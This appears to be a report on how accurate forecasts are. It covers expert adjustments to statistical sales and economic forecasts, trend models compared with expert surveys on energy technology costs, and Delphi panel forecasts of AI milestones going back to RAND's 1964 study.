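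Banning small adjustments has not generally improved forecasts, even though such adjustments often reflect weak information. *Forecasting* reports an experiment in which neither a ban nor guidance on when to adjust helped. Fildes and colleagues recalculated their companies' forecasts without the smaller half of the adjustments and found no general improvement. A ban removes only small changes, which do little damage, and leaves the large mistakes in place. A cap on large adjustments would prevent some of those mistakes, but it would also stop experts from responding fully to a major event that the model cannot predict.

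A company with good records can correct an expert's past bias statistically. Theil's method fits a straight line relating past outcomes to the expert's past forecasts, then uses the line to correct new ones. If the line is

outcome = 10 + 0.8 × forecast

then a forecast of 120 becomes 106. The study *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression* warns that this can reduce accuracy when conditions change, because it corrects for a bias that no longer exists. Giving more weight to recent forecasts can help. Experts may also respond to the correction itself. Fildes and colleagues suggest that forecasters might put in less effort, or distort their numbers to cancel a correction they expect.

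The correction will also mislead if the expert's number is a decision rather than a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's planners would raise a demand forecast of, say, 500 units to 550 to keep shops from running out of stock. Goodwin (1996), in *Statistical correction of judgmental point forecasts and decisions*, classes such numbers as decisions because they account for the different costs of ordering too much and too little. A bias correction would treat the extra 50 units as an error and remove them. Fildes and Goodwin advise planners to forecast the most likely demand first and then add any safety margin separately.

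## When do expert adjustments improve accuracy?

Expert adjustments help most when the expert has recent, reliable information that the model lacks. Economic forecasters often have such information, and their adjustments improve accuracy more often than not. Demand planners seem to have it less often, or to use it less well. Their adjustments improve the forecasts for only about half of their products, and they do better when they lower a forecast than when they raise it.

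### The four companies

The best-known evidence on accuracy comes from the four companies whose procedures are described in the previous section: a drug maker, a food maker, a household products maker and a retailer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from them in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*. On average, adjustments improved accuracy at every company except the retailer.

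Adjusting the forecasts took a lot of time. The food maker's planners changed more than 90% of their forecasts, and the drug maker held 17 review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of staff time. The retailer's four forecasters changed only about 8% of theirs, but they made over 26,000 forecasts every week.

The table gives average percentage errors for the adjusted forecasts, taken from the 2006 working paper by Fildes and colleagues. The "last sales" column shows the error from using the previous period's sales as the forecast.

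| Planners' change | Number | Last sales | Baseline | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |

Planners at the manufacturers increased the average error by 10.5 percentage points when they raised a forecast and reduced it by 20.3 points when they lowered one. Overall, their changes reduced the error by 3.6 points. Fildes and Goodwin write that the improvement would have been over 20 points if the planners had been allowed only to lower forecasts. That figure seems to cover only the forecasts they lowered. Averaged over all the forecasts they changed, the improvement would be about 9 points.

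Percentage errors also exaggerate the contrast, because they penalize overestimates more than underestimates. The median error of the forecasts that the manufacturers raised fell from 20.2% to 17.6%, so the higher average came from a minority of very bad changes. But upward changes were also in the wrong direction more often than downward changes (about 34% compared with 28%), a measure that ignores the size of the error.

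The manufacturers' planners were fairly good at choosing which forecasts to change, but they overestimated how much good news would increase sales. The forecasts they raised typically went from about 10% too low to about 9% too high, while those they lowered went from 14% too high to 2% too low.

The retailer's results are weaker evidence of forecasting skill, because many of its planners' apparent errors were deliberate safety margins. Their downward changes reduced the error considerably, but using last week's sales as the forecast would have reduced it further, so the changes may mostly have corrected a poor baseline. The manufacturers' downward-adjusted forecasts were more accurate than both the baseline and last period's sales, which suggests that those planners knew something useful.

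Larger changes were more reliable than smaller ones. Among the manufacturers' upward changes, 55% of the smaller half were in the right direction, compared with 74% of the larger half. For downward changes, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that planners need good evidence before they risk a large change in front of senior managers, but make many small changes to show that they are doing their job.

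### Optimism or caution?

Fildes and Goodwin blame the poor upward changes on optimism and on enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. They also considered whether planners had foreseen real increases but expected them too soon. If so, a planner who wrongly raised a forecast one month should usually have been right to raise it the next. But when the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast after a change in the wrong direction, they were wrong again 43% of the time.

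Mathews and Diamantopoulos found a similar pattern in a series of studies at a British healthcare company. According to the summary in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), managers improved accuracy overall and were good at identifying inaccurate forecasts to revise. Their large downward changes helped, but their upward changes, especially small ones, reduced accuracy on average.

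Planners may also raise forecasts because they fear shortages, even when they don't expect higher sales. Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024), in *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, ran an experiment with 313 people, over 85% of them experienced forecasters. Some saw a high service-level target, which meant the company wanted a 98.5% chance of having enough stock. Such a target should affect how much the company orders but not how much it expects to sell. Participants still tended to forecast too high when the target was high, particularly during sales promotions.

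Warning planners about optimism won't help much if they are adding a safety margin instead. Optimism and safety margins are hard to tell apart from company records alone, because both make the forecast too high.

### Six sets of company data

Fildes and colleagues (2025) pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments improved accuracy and reduced bias for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, typically improved them.

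According to Fahimnia and colleagues, the share of cases in which adjustment improved accuracy ranged around that average from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another. A company therefore can't assume that its own planners improve about half of its forecasts, and has to calculate their forecast value added instead.

The pooled data gave only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information the software lacked. They seemed to respond more to cues that had little or no bearing on future sales.

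A statistical correction for planners' biases improved the pooled forecasts. In the four-company study, Fildes and colleagues estimated how much weight planners' changes deserved, then tested those weights on later data. For forecasts that the manufacturers had raised, the correction cut the average error from 42.5% to 32.9%. On this measure, it removed most of the error that the planners' changes had added, but the result was still slightly worse than the unadjusted baseline's 32.3%. For forecasts they had lowered, the correction made little difference, because the planners were already weighting bad news roughly correctly.

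### Habit and repeated mistakes

Some experts change forecasts largely out of habit. In *Properties of expert adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts*, Franses and Legerstee (2009) studied how experts in 37 countries adjusted a drug company's model-based sales forecasts. (An SKU, or stock keeping unit, is a single product line.) The experts changed the model's forecast about 90% of the time. Their changes were largely predictable, and an expert's earlier adjustment counted about three times as much in predicting the next one as the model's past errors did. If the experts had mainly been responding to fresh news, their changes should have been harder to predict from the previous ones.

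Franses and Legerstee (2010), in *Do experts' adjustments on model-based SKU-level forecasts improve forecast quality?*, concluded that the experts' adjusted forecasts were at best as good as the model's and more often worse, because the experts gave their own contribution too much weight. Franses and Legerstee (2013), in *Do statistical forecasting models for SKU-level data benefit from including past expert knowledge?*, added the experts' past judgments to the statistical models as extra variables. On average, the experts did not seem to know anything important that the models had left out, though their judgments could help when a model performed poorly.

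Petropoulos, Fildes and Goodwin, in *Do 'big losses' in judgmental adjustments to statistical forecasts affect experts' behaviour?*, used the same company's data to examine what experts do after a bad adjustment. They divided each adjustment by the amount needed to make the forecast perfect. A ratio of 1 is a perfect adjustment, a ratio between 0 and 2 improves the forecast, and a negative ratio means the expert moved the forecast in the wrong direction. They called an adjustment a big loss if it more than doubled the baseline's error, which happens when the ratio is below −1 or above 3. For example, if the baseline is 100 and sales are 110, an expert who forecasts 135 has a ratio of 3.5 and increases the error from 10 to 25.

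Of more than 18,000 adjustments, 49% improved accuracy and about 25% were big losses. An adjustment can count as a big loss even if the resulting error is small, when the baseline forecast was already accurate. For example, if the baseline is 100 and sales are 101, raising the forecast to 104 counts as a big loss, although the error only grows from 1 unit to 3.

More worryingly, after a big loss from raising a forecast far too much, the experts were more likely than usual to make another large increase the next month. Adjusted forecasts in the month after a big loss had errors about 14% larger than the model's. In other months, adjustments reduced the model's errors by about 2%.

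Petropoulos and colleagues tested some possible justifications for the experts' occasional huge increases. The experts might have expected a real event too early, but then the model's forecasts should have been unusually inaccurate when the event happened, and they weren't. The experts might also have wanted to avoid shortages of medicines, but that would lead to steady, moderate increases. The researchers conclude that the experts made bold changes based on poor information and stuck with them. They reached this explanation by elimination, though, since the data did not include what the experts knew at the time.

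The study also complicates the advice to trust large adjustments. The smaller half of the adjustments barely changed accuracy, while the largest quarter made errors 7% larger than the model's. At the four companies, large changes seem to have reflected strong evidence, but a large change is not a sign of strong evidence if the forecaster would also make one on weak evidence.

The adjustments experts made after a big loss contained some information but were far too large. When Petropoulos and colleagues halved every one of them, the errors in those months went from 14% larger than the model's to 3.5% smaller.

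### Why economists do better

In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, compared the published forecasts of four prominent American forecasters with what their models had produced before any adjustment. The adjustments improved 62% of 841 forecasts for the next quarter. They also reduced the typical error in 54 of 71 combinations of forecaster and economic variable, on a measure that counts large misses heavily, so a few large misses did not usually cancel out the improvements.

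In *The State of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, a review of American and British forecasts, Fildes and Stekler (1999) concluded that the evidence "unequivocally favors" judgmental intervention. Fildes and his colleagues later gave demand planners a much weaker endorsement.

Much of the difference probably comes from the information available to forecasters. The economic models used quarterly data, but a forecaster could look up current interest rates at any time. Adjustments improved 90% of the next-quarter forecasts for short-term rates. There were no reliable current data for imports or business inventories, and adjustments improved only 36% of the forecasts for imports and 46% of those for changes in inventories.

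Some of McNees's results don't fit this explanation. Adjustments improved 74% of the corporate profit forecasts, although profit figures come out late, but only 56% of the money supply forecasts, although money supply data came out weekly. Timely data seem to help, but forecasters also need to know what the data imply.

Fildes and Stekler describe another test, in which Artis and Zhang (1990) compared a statistical model with the International Monetary Fund's forecasts for seven large economies. The IMF relied heavily on judgment. For inflation in the current year, the model was more accurate than the IMF in two of the seven countries, and in five when it received one more quarter of data. For growth, the model was more accurate in one country without the extra data and two with it, so the IMF's staff may have had some other advantage there. The model also had revised data that was not yet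 available to the IMF, which makes the IMF's record on growth more impressive.

Judgment may be especially valuable during a crisis. Cook, Lusompa and Matschke, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compared model-based forecasts of American trade during the COVID-19 pandemic with hybrid forecasts that combined a model with judgment. The hybrids were more accurate at the low point of the pandemic, but not materially so during the recovery or at longer horizons. In spring 2020, economists had fresh news of closed ports and empty shops, which gave them no comparable advantage in forecasting trade two years later.

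The two groups differ in more than information. A demand planner may have hundreds of products to forecast and a sales department hoping for high numbers, while an economic forecaster can spend days on about twenty variables. Model quality matters too. McNees points out that adjustments look most valuable when the model is especially poor.

Even the economists adjusted too much. About 26% of their next-quarter adjustments were in the wrong direction, and another 11% were in the right direction but so large that they increased the error. McNees calculated the weight that each forecaster should have given to their adjustments of each variable. The best weight was lower than the one the forecaster used in 32 cases and higher in 13, and the rest were too close to judge. More often than not, the adjustments contained useful information but were too large.

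### Why people adjust too much

Participants in laboratory studies often adjust statistical forecasts even when they have no extra information, and Fildes and colleagues cite evidence that this is partly because people mistake random variation for a trend. Lim and O'Connor (1995) found that participants kept adjusting even when a screen showed them that their changes were reducing accuracy and losing them money. In other experiments, participants who had reliable information about a coming event, such as a promotion, usually improved the forecast unless random variation hid the event's effect.

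Explanations are also easy to invent after the fact. Fildes and Goodwin repeat an example from Nassim Taleb's *The Black Swan*. In December 2003, US government bonds rose after the capture of Saddam Hussein, then fell half an hour later, and Bloomberg News attributed both movements to the capture. Planners in review meetings explained movements in sales graphs in much the same way. A statistical forecast treats most such movements as noise.

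People also adjust forecasts because they want control. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer (1975), people who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted far more money to give it up than people who had been handed one, although choosing did not improve their chances. Fildes and Goodwin argue that adjusting a forecast creates a similar illusion, because it takes skill and effort, which people expect to give them control. A consultant told them that people in review meetings tend to change more of the forecasts they discuss early, before they get tired. This is only an anecdote, but a company could easily check it by shuffling the order of the forecasts.

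People tend to lose trust in an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, which is called algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. The *Forecasting* review notes that rare large errors are particularly memorable and can destroy trust in a model that is accurate overall. People may also discount a computer's forecast because they can follow their own reasoning but not the computer's.

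In a later experiment (2018), the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. Small adjustments may therefore have a benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. A planner who would otherwise ignore the software may accept its forecast if allowed to change it by 2%.

But algorithm aversion does not explain all the company evidence. At most of the four companies, planners gave the software's forecast too much weight. The drug company's experts also kept making the same kind of adjustment after it had failed badly, so they were more forgiving of their own mistakes than participants in the experiments were of a model's mistakes.

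### What carries over to technology

Demand planners get hundreds of results a year and find out within weeks whether an adjustment helped, whereas someone who adjusts a ten-year forecast of battery costs gets one result, a decade later. The drug company's experts repeated their mistakes even though they saw outcomes quickly, but Petropoulos and colleagues cite a study by Legerstee and Franses (2014) in which experts became more accurate after receiving explicit feedback on their performance. Technology forecasters can seldom get such feedback, and their biases are hard to correct statistically because that takes a long record of past adjustments.

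Fresh information is probably important in technology forecasting too. An engineer who knows that a large factory has just opened may be able to improve a cost forecast for next year, much as an economist can use this week's interest rates. That knowledge may help little with a forecast of costs in 15 years, because many other factories will have opened by then.

The evidence on longer horizons is thin and somewhat mixed. McNees found that adjustments reduced the typical error in 54 of 71 cases one quarter ahead but only 45 of 71 two years ahead. Two of the four forecasters accounted for the whole decline, and the data covered just three years. *Experts' adjustment to model-based SKU-level forecasts* (Franses and Legerstee, 2011) found that drug experts made forecasts less accurate at every horizon but did the least harm at the longest ones, which were months rather than decades ahead.

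The finding that upward adjustments to sales forecasts are biased is harder to apply to technology forecasts. People developing a technology may adjust a forecast toward faster progress because they are hopeful about it, as a sales team is about a promotion. But sales planners also raise forecasts to avoid running out of stock, a motive technology forecasters usually don't have. Halving every upward adjustment might improve a company's sales forecasts but could make a technology forecast worse if the experts were already too cautious.

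## Do experts forecast technology better than trend models do?

Experts usually don't forecast better than trend models when a technology has a record of past costs. In the most direct comparison, simple trend models came closer than experts to the 2019 costs of five of six energy technologies. However, experts did about as well as a trend on onshore wind and better on offshore wind, and a trend model can't forecast a technology without a record. Most of the evidence comes from single surveys with no feedback, so it doesn't show how a full Delphi study would have done.

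### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law began as a prediction by Gordon Moore, later the head of Intel, that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Forecasters now use the name for any constant yearly percentage change. If a technology costs *p*₀ today and gets cheaper by a fraction *r* every year, its cost after *t* years is

*p* = *p*₀ × (1 − *r*)^*t*

Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, ties cost to experience instead of time. If *Q* is the total number of units ever produced and *Q*₀ is the total today, then

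*p* = *p*₀ × (*Q* / *Q*₀)^(−*b*)

Each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by the same percentage, called the learning rate, which equals 1 − 2^(−*b*). With a learning rate of 20%, *b* is about 0.32, and a product that costs $100 when the world has made a million units will cost $80 at two million and $64 at four million.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecast as long as production grows steadily. If cumulative production doubles every two years and the learning rate is 20%, the cost falls by 10.6% a year. The forecasts diverge when growth changes. If each doubling starts to take four years, Wright's law predicts that a cost of $100 will fall to $51 over the next 12 years, while Moore's law still predicts $26.

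*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six such formulas on 62 technologies by hindcasting (fitting a model to the early part of a record and forecasting the rest). Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. Nagy and colleagues found that production tends to grow exponentially, which makes the two laws hard to tell apart. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that the two laws' errors usually had the same sign and a similar size, so averaging their forecasts would remove little error.

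Forecasting costs with Wright's law also requires a forecast of production, whereas a hindcast can use the actual production figures. For example, *From Sputnik to Starship* forecasts that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. This assumes that the payload sent into orbit keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average growth rate between 2010 and 2025. If demand for satellites levels off, the forecast could be wrong even with the right learning rate.

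### A range from past errors

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) work out how large the error in a Moore's law forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant trend plus a random shock with a permanent effect. The forecaster estimates the trend as the average yearly change over the last *m* years and extends it from the latest cost.

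If the yearly shocks are independent and have standard deviation *K*, the variance of the error *h* years ahead is

*K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*m*)

The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The second comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. For a 20-year forecast, the expression in parentheses is 20 + 80 = 100 with five yearly changes and 20 + 20 = 40 with 20 yearly changes. A short record also makes *K* uncertain, which widens the range further.

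To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each using only five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the formula implied. The formula fitted well once they allowed for runs of good and bad years.

They then forecast the price of solar modules, which had been falling by about 10% a year and was $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their figures imply a median forecast for 2030 of about $0.15 in 2013 dollars, with a 90% range from $0.03 to $0.82, so the model gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. In 2024, during a glut, Chinese factories were selling modules for roughly $0.10 per watt, or about $0.07 in 2013 dollars, which is around the bottom of the model's 90% range for that year.

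The hindcasts probably make trend models look somewhat more accurate than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear electricity. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than the model predicted when forecasting more than about 11 years ahead. But experts did badly on nuclear power too. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

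### Experts and models on the same costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests expert and model forecasts against actual 2019 costs for the six energy technologies that had enough data. The expert forecasts came from earlier surveys. The model forecasts came from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, starting from various years in the past.

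Each forecast included a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the actual cost about 90% of the time. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did, probably partly because the models' ranges were wider. When Meng and colleagues forecast 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. Since a forecaster can capture more outcomes by widening the range, it is also useful to compare the middle values of the forecasts with the actual costs.

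The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a press release from the Italian climate research center CMCC. If the two methods were equally good, the models would still win at least five of the six comparisons about 11% of the time, even if the results were independent. The results were not independent, because the costs of energy technologies are correlated. The researchers warn against concluding that models are better in most cases, and no forecast in the comparison looked more than ten years ahead.

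The experts may also have faced a harder question. *Informed investments in clean energy technologies* (Trancik, Baker and colleagues, 2025) explains that such surveys ask how a technology will respond to a given level of investment. If governments then spent more than the survey assumed, the forecasts could be too high even if the experts understood the technology perfectly.

For five of the six technologies, the median forecasts from both methods were higher than the actual 2019 costs. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces changed the energy sector in ways that neither past data nor experts had captured. Averaging the expert and model forecasts would not have removed this shared bias.

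### Two surveys of wind experts

Trend models have no clear advantage for wind power. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues surveyed 163 wind experts in 2015 about the cost of electricity from new wind farms. *Expert Elicitation Survey on Future Wind Energy Costs* (2016) reports a median forecast that costs would fall 24–30% by 2030, depending on the type of wind farm. The experts gave a 10% chance that costs would fall by more than 40% by then.

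*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) reports that costs fell by 28–36% for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind between 2014 and 2019. Costs fell about as far in those five years as the median expert had expected them to fall in about 15. They even fell faster than in the experts' low-cost scenario, which was supposed to have only a 10% chance of overestimating costs.

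Low interest rates and cheap materials explain only a small part of the gap, equal to perhaps 5% of the cost of onshore wind. Wiser and colleagues suggest that the experts underestimated the pressure from auctions, in which developers compete to sell power at the lowest price. Turbines also grew faster than expected. The experts had named turbine size as the most important source of savings, and turbines grew almost half as much in five years as the experts had forecast for the 16 years to 2030.

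For onshore wind, a learning curve would have been no more accurate than the experts. Costs had historically fallen by 10–20% with each doubling of capacity, and the experts' median forecast was consistent with that rate. From 2014 to 2019, costs actually fell by 35–46% per doubling. For offshore wind, the experts did better than a trend would have. Offshore costs had risen between 2000 and 2014, so a forecast that extended the trend would probably have shown further increases. The experts correctly expected costs to start falling, although they greatly underestimated the speed.

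Wiser and colleagues conclude that expert surveys are no less accurate than other methods of forecasting wind power costs. They run such surveys and so have a stake in the answer, but offshore wind supports their conclusion. Specialists could see that the industry was still learning to build at sea and was about to mature, although past costs suggested otherwise.

For onshore wind, the more accurate experts in the 2015 survey tended to know the whole system rather than one component, and to know several regions. The more accurate experts had also forecast lower costs and given wider ranges. Their accuracy is weak evidence of greater skill, because costs fell so fast that anyone inclined to optimism would have scored well.

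In 2020 the researchers repeated the survey with 140 experts. The median cost forecasts for 2050 were about half what they had been in 2015, mainly because the experts started from the lower costs of 2019. They expected costs to fall from there by roughly the same percentages as before. Their forecast for onshore wind implied a learning rate of 13%, which was in line with the long-term record but far below the rate of the previous five years.

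This could be stubbornness or good judgment, since a burst of rapid progress may not last. If the experts had extended the 2014–2019 trend to 2050, they would have relied on five unusual years. The forecasts for 2035 will be a better test than the first five years were.

### Too cautious about batteries, too hopeful about fusion

The falling costs of several technologies, including wind, have surprised experts. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites 1,100 expert forecasts on electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. The paper instead proposes a learning rate of 28%, which gives a forecast of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050.

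That forecast also depends heavily on judgment. Going from $100 to $27 at a 28% learning rate takes about four doublings of cumulative production, which would take only about six years if production kept growing at its recent 60% a year. The forecast for 2050 therefore seems to assume that growth will slow sharply, and the result depends on when that happens.

Ajay Gambhir, a researcher who has reviewed cost forecasting methods, gave Quartz a social explanation for experts' caution. He said that those who predict an 80% fall in costs in ten years "risk getting laughed out of the room", even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Trancik and colleagues suggest a psychological explanation, that people are bad at imagining how small improvements add up. They treat experts' pessimism as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

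Besides the low forecasts for nuclear power, *Too cheap to meter?* (2026) finds signs that experts are too optimistic about fusion. It calculates the learning rates implied by cost estimates for the first and tenth fusion plants of a given type. The averages range from 19.5% to 30% across three approaches to fusion, which the paper judges infeasible given the record of comparable technologies such as fission plants. Nobody has built a commercial fusion plant, so these estimates can't be checked against actual costs.

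The difference may come from how modular each technology is. Factories make millions of identical solar cells and battery cells, and each batch is a chance to improve, while nuclear plants are large, few and often customized. In the 2030 forecasts by Meng and colleagues, the models' cost estimates were lower than the experts' for more modular technologies and higher for less modular ones. If that pattern holds, applying the same correction for expert pessimism to every technology would improve forecasts for batteries but worsen those for nuclear plants.

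### Old long-range forecasts

Mullins's study covers a much longer period and more subjects but is a less direct comparison. Mullins took forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. The researchers could verify 435 of the 761 forecasts clear enough to assess. They judged success by the 30% margin, or by the forecaster's own range if there was one.

The table gives the success rates, leaving out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

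| Method | Successes | Verified forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 38 | 80 | 48% |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 15 | 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 | 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 | 133 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 10 | 61 | 16% |

Trend analysis was three times as successful as expert opinion. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study, so the expert result reflects almost entirely a single Delphi study. That study's questions were also unusually ambiguous. One item was a forecast that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942. The researchers assumed they were misreading such items but still had to decide what the panel had meant.

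The trend forecasts came mainly from two documents. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, 19 of 28 forecasts (68%) succeeded. In a United Nations report on urban and rural populations, which was not about technology, 17 of 40 (43%) succeeded. In a third document, on agriculture, only 2 of 10 did. Such wide variation within one method suggests that the subject and the authors mattered at least as much as the method.

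The questions may also have differed in difficulty. Trend extrapolation can only forecast quantities that people already measure, and these often change gradually. Gordon and Helmer asked about things that did not exist yet, such as fusion power and weather control. If the two groups had swapped questions, RAND's panelists might have done well and NASA's analysts badly.

Mullins also found that success rates hardly changed with the length of the forecast, at 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. But the allowed margin of error grows with the forecast's length, so these rates don't show that distant events are as easy to date as near ones. A 30-year forecast, for example, counts as a success if the event happens within nine years of the predicted date.

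Shannon Fye, Mullins and other colleagues looked only at technology in an earlier study, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013). Quantitative methods were again the most accurate, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. However, the events experts forecast were the most likely to have happened at some point. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. That fits the Japanese surveys, whose high realization rates did not depend on the dates. It could also mean that experts chose safer events to forecast.

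Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti judged experts more favorably in 2018. They assessed forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020 and found their overall accuracy to be quite high. Accuracy differed sharply between information technologies and weapons or other systems with physical effects, so a good record in one field may not carry over to another. Their result shows that experts can make useful forecasts 20 to 30 years ahead, but they did not compare the forecasts with a trend model, so it is unclear whether a simpler method would have done as well.

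### Adding judgment to a trend

Experts and trend models are less separate than these comparisons suggest, because someone has to choose the model. *The structure of technological learning* illustrates this with electrolyzers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. Forecasters can assume that manufacturers worldwide learn from one another, or that learning happens mostly within each region or design. Both assumptions are defensible, but they can lead to very different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate. Baumgartner, Way and colleagues, in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, describe unreliable forecasts that resulted from selective data, ad hoc assumptions and models fitted too closely to the past.

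Modelers have often made trend forecasts less ambitious by assuming a minimum cost, or floor, for a technology. Way, Ives and colleagues (2021) found in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that actual costs fell below such floors. For solar power, plain trend extrapolation did much better than large models of the energy economy. An expert who adds a floor makes a strong claim about physics or materials, and these forecasters lacked good evidence for it. Real limits do exist, though. Gambhir (2021) mentions material shortages and efficiency limits, either of which could stop a cost from falling as it has in the past.

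Few studies have directly tested expert adjustment of technology trends. Mullins cites a 1983 experiment by Carbone and colleagues in which accuracy fell when people revised quantitative forecasts, but the experiment covered time series in general, not technology trends specifically. There is much more evidence on adjustment from companies, but it covers sales forecasts a few months ahead.

A more promising approach is to ask experts about things they can observe. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues (2024) for technologies with little cost data. Experts rate how complex each component is and how much it must be customized for each site. The researchers then take a range of learning rates from past technologies with similar ratings, so the experts don't have to guess future costs.

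Sievert and colleagues checked the method on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat. The projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but wide ranges overlap easily. Experts who already know how cheap solar panels became may also rate them differently from a technology that is still new.

Trancik and colleagues suggest another combination, in which experts see how costs might fall with time and experience before they answer. This could counter the tendency to underestimate cumulative progress, but it could also anchor experts on the trend and keep them from reporting what they know about a coming break in it. Researchers could measure both effects by asking one group to forecast without seeing the trend and another to adjust it. Solar, wind and battery costs are published often enough to calculate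 each group's forecast value added within about five years.

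## What have Delphi panels forecast about AI?

Delphi panels have predicted when AI would gain particular abilities, ranked the problems people should work on, and estimated how much harm AI might do. Later events can show whether a predicted date was right, but not whether one problem deserved a higher ranking than another. An estimate of harm can be scored only if the panel stated what would count as harm, by when, and under what conditions.

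The oldest forecasts that gave dates, from 1964, mostly predicted developments too early, some by decades. In a 2025 study, panelists estimated, on average, a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years. They have no record of accuracy on such questions.

### RAND's automation panel

Gordon and Helmer reported their automation panel's forecasts for 25 developments, several of which people would now call AI. Most of the medians appear only on a chart, but the items are listed from earliest median to latest, so the stated medians put limits on the others. Automatic translation, for example, is listed after air traffic control that tracks every aircraft (1974) and before the widespread use of automatic decision-making by management (1979), so its median must lie between those years. The table gives such a range for every item except the one on IQ tests.

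| Development | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Fluent from about 2016 |
| Office automation displacing 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Not on that scale |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | 1979–1990 | Worked in a trial by 1979, little used |
| Widespread robots for refuse, housework and sewers | 1979–1990 | Robot vacuum cleaners from the early 2000s |
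| Machine scoring above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Not before the 2020s |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | 1990–2010 | Driverless taxis from 2020 |

The science panel also forecast automatic translation, with a median date between 1971 and 1975. That forecast does little to confirm the automation panel's date, because every respondent received all six panels' questionnaires and some answered more than one.

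Both panels did well if their forecasts are read loosely, since the US Air Force began using a program called Systran to translate Russian in 1970. But the automation panel's item specified correct grammar. In 1966 an American government committee reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and free online translations were still clumsy in the 2000s. They became much more fluent around 2016, when Google switched to neural networks, about 40 years after the panel's median date.

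The forecast for automated diagnosis from medical symptoms came closer. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that identified bacterial infections and recommended antibiotics. In a blind evaluation published in 1979, specialists rated its recommendations at least as highly as those of Stanford faculty. A minority of the RAND panel had expected automated diagnosis to take more than 20 years, partly because bacteria adapt, so the method would need constant revision. They underestimated the software, but hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care, and it was unclear from the question whether a working prototype would count.

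The item on IQ tests is worded more exactly because Gordon and Helmer kept rewriting it. They first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and the answers spread so widely that the upper quartile was "never". They then asked when a machine would comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with a quartile range from 1985 to 2025. In the last questionnaire, they specified that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990, and the quartile range narrowed to 1984 to 2000.

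Before that last round, the panelists also saw a minority's argument that the machine would arrive within 20 years, because researchers would already have solved problems such as general pattern recognition. Either this argument or the easier definition could explain the earlier median. The argument was badly wrong, since computers still struggled to recognize ordinary objects in photographs in 2000. The panelists agreed much more closely after the rounds, but language models began to answer general IQ tests only in the 2020s, 30 years or more after the median date. At the study's typical ratio between 50% and 90% dates, the panel would have been 90% confident of such a machine by about 2011.

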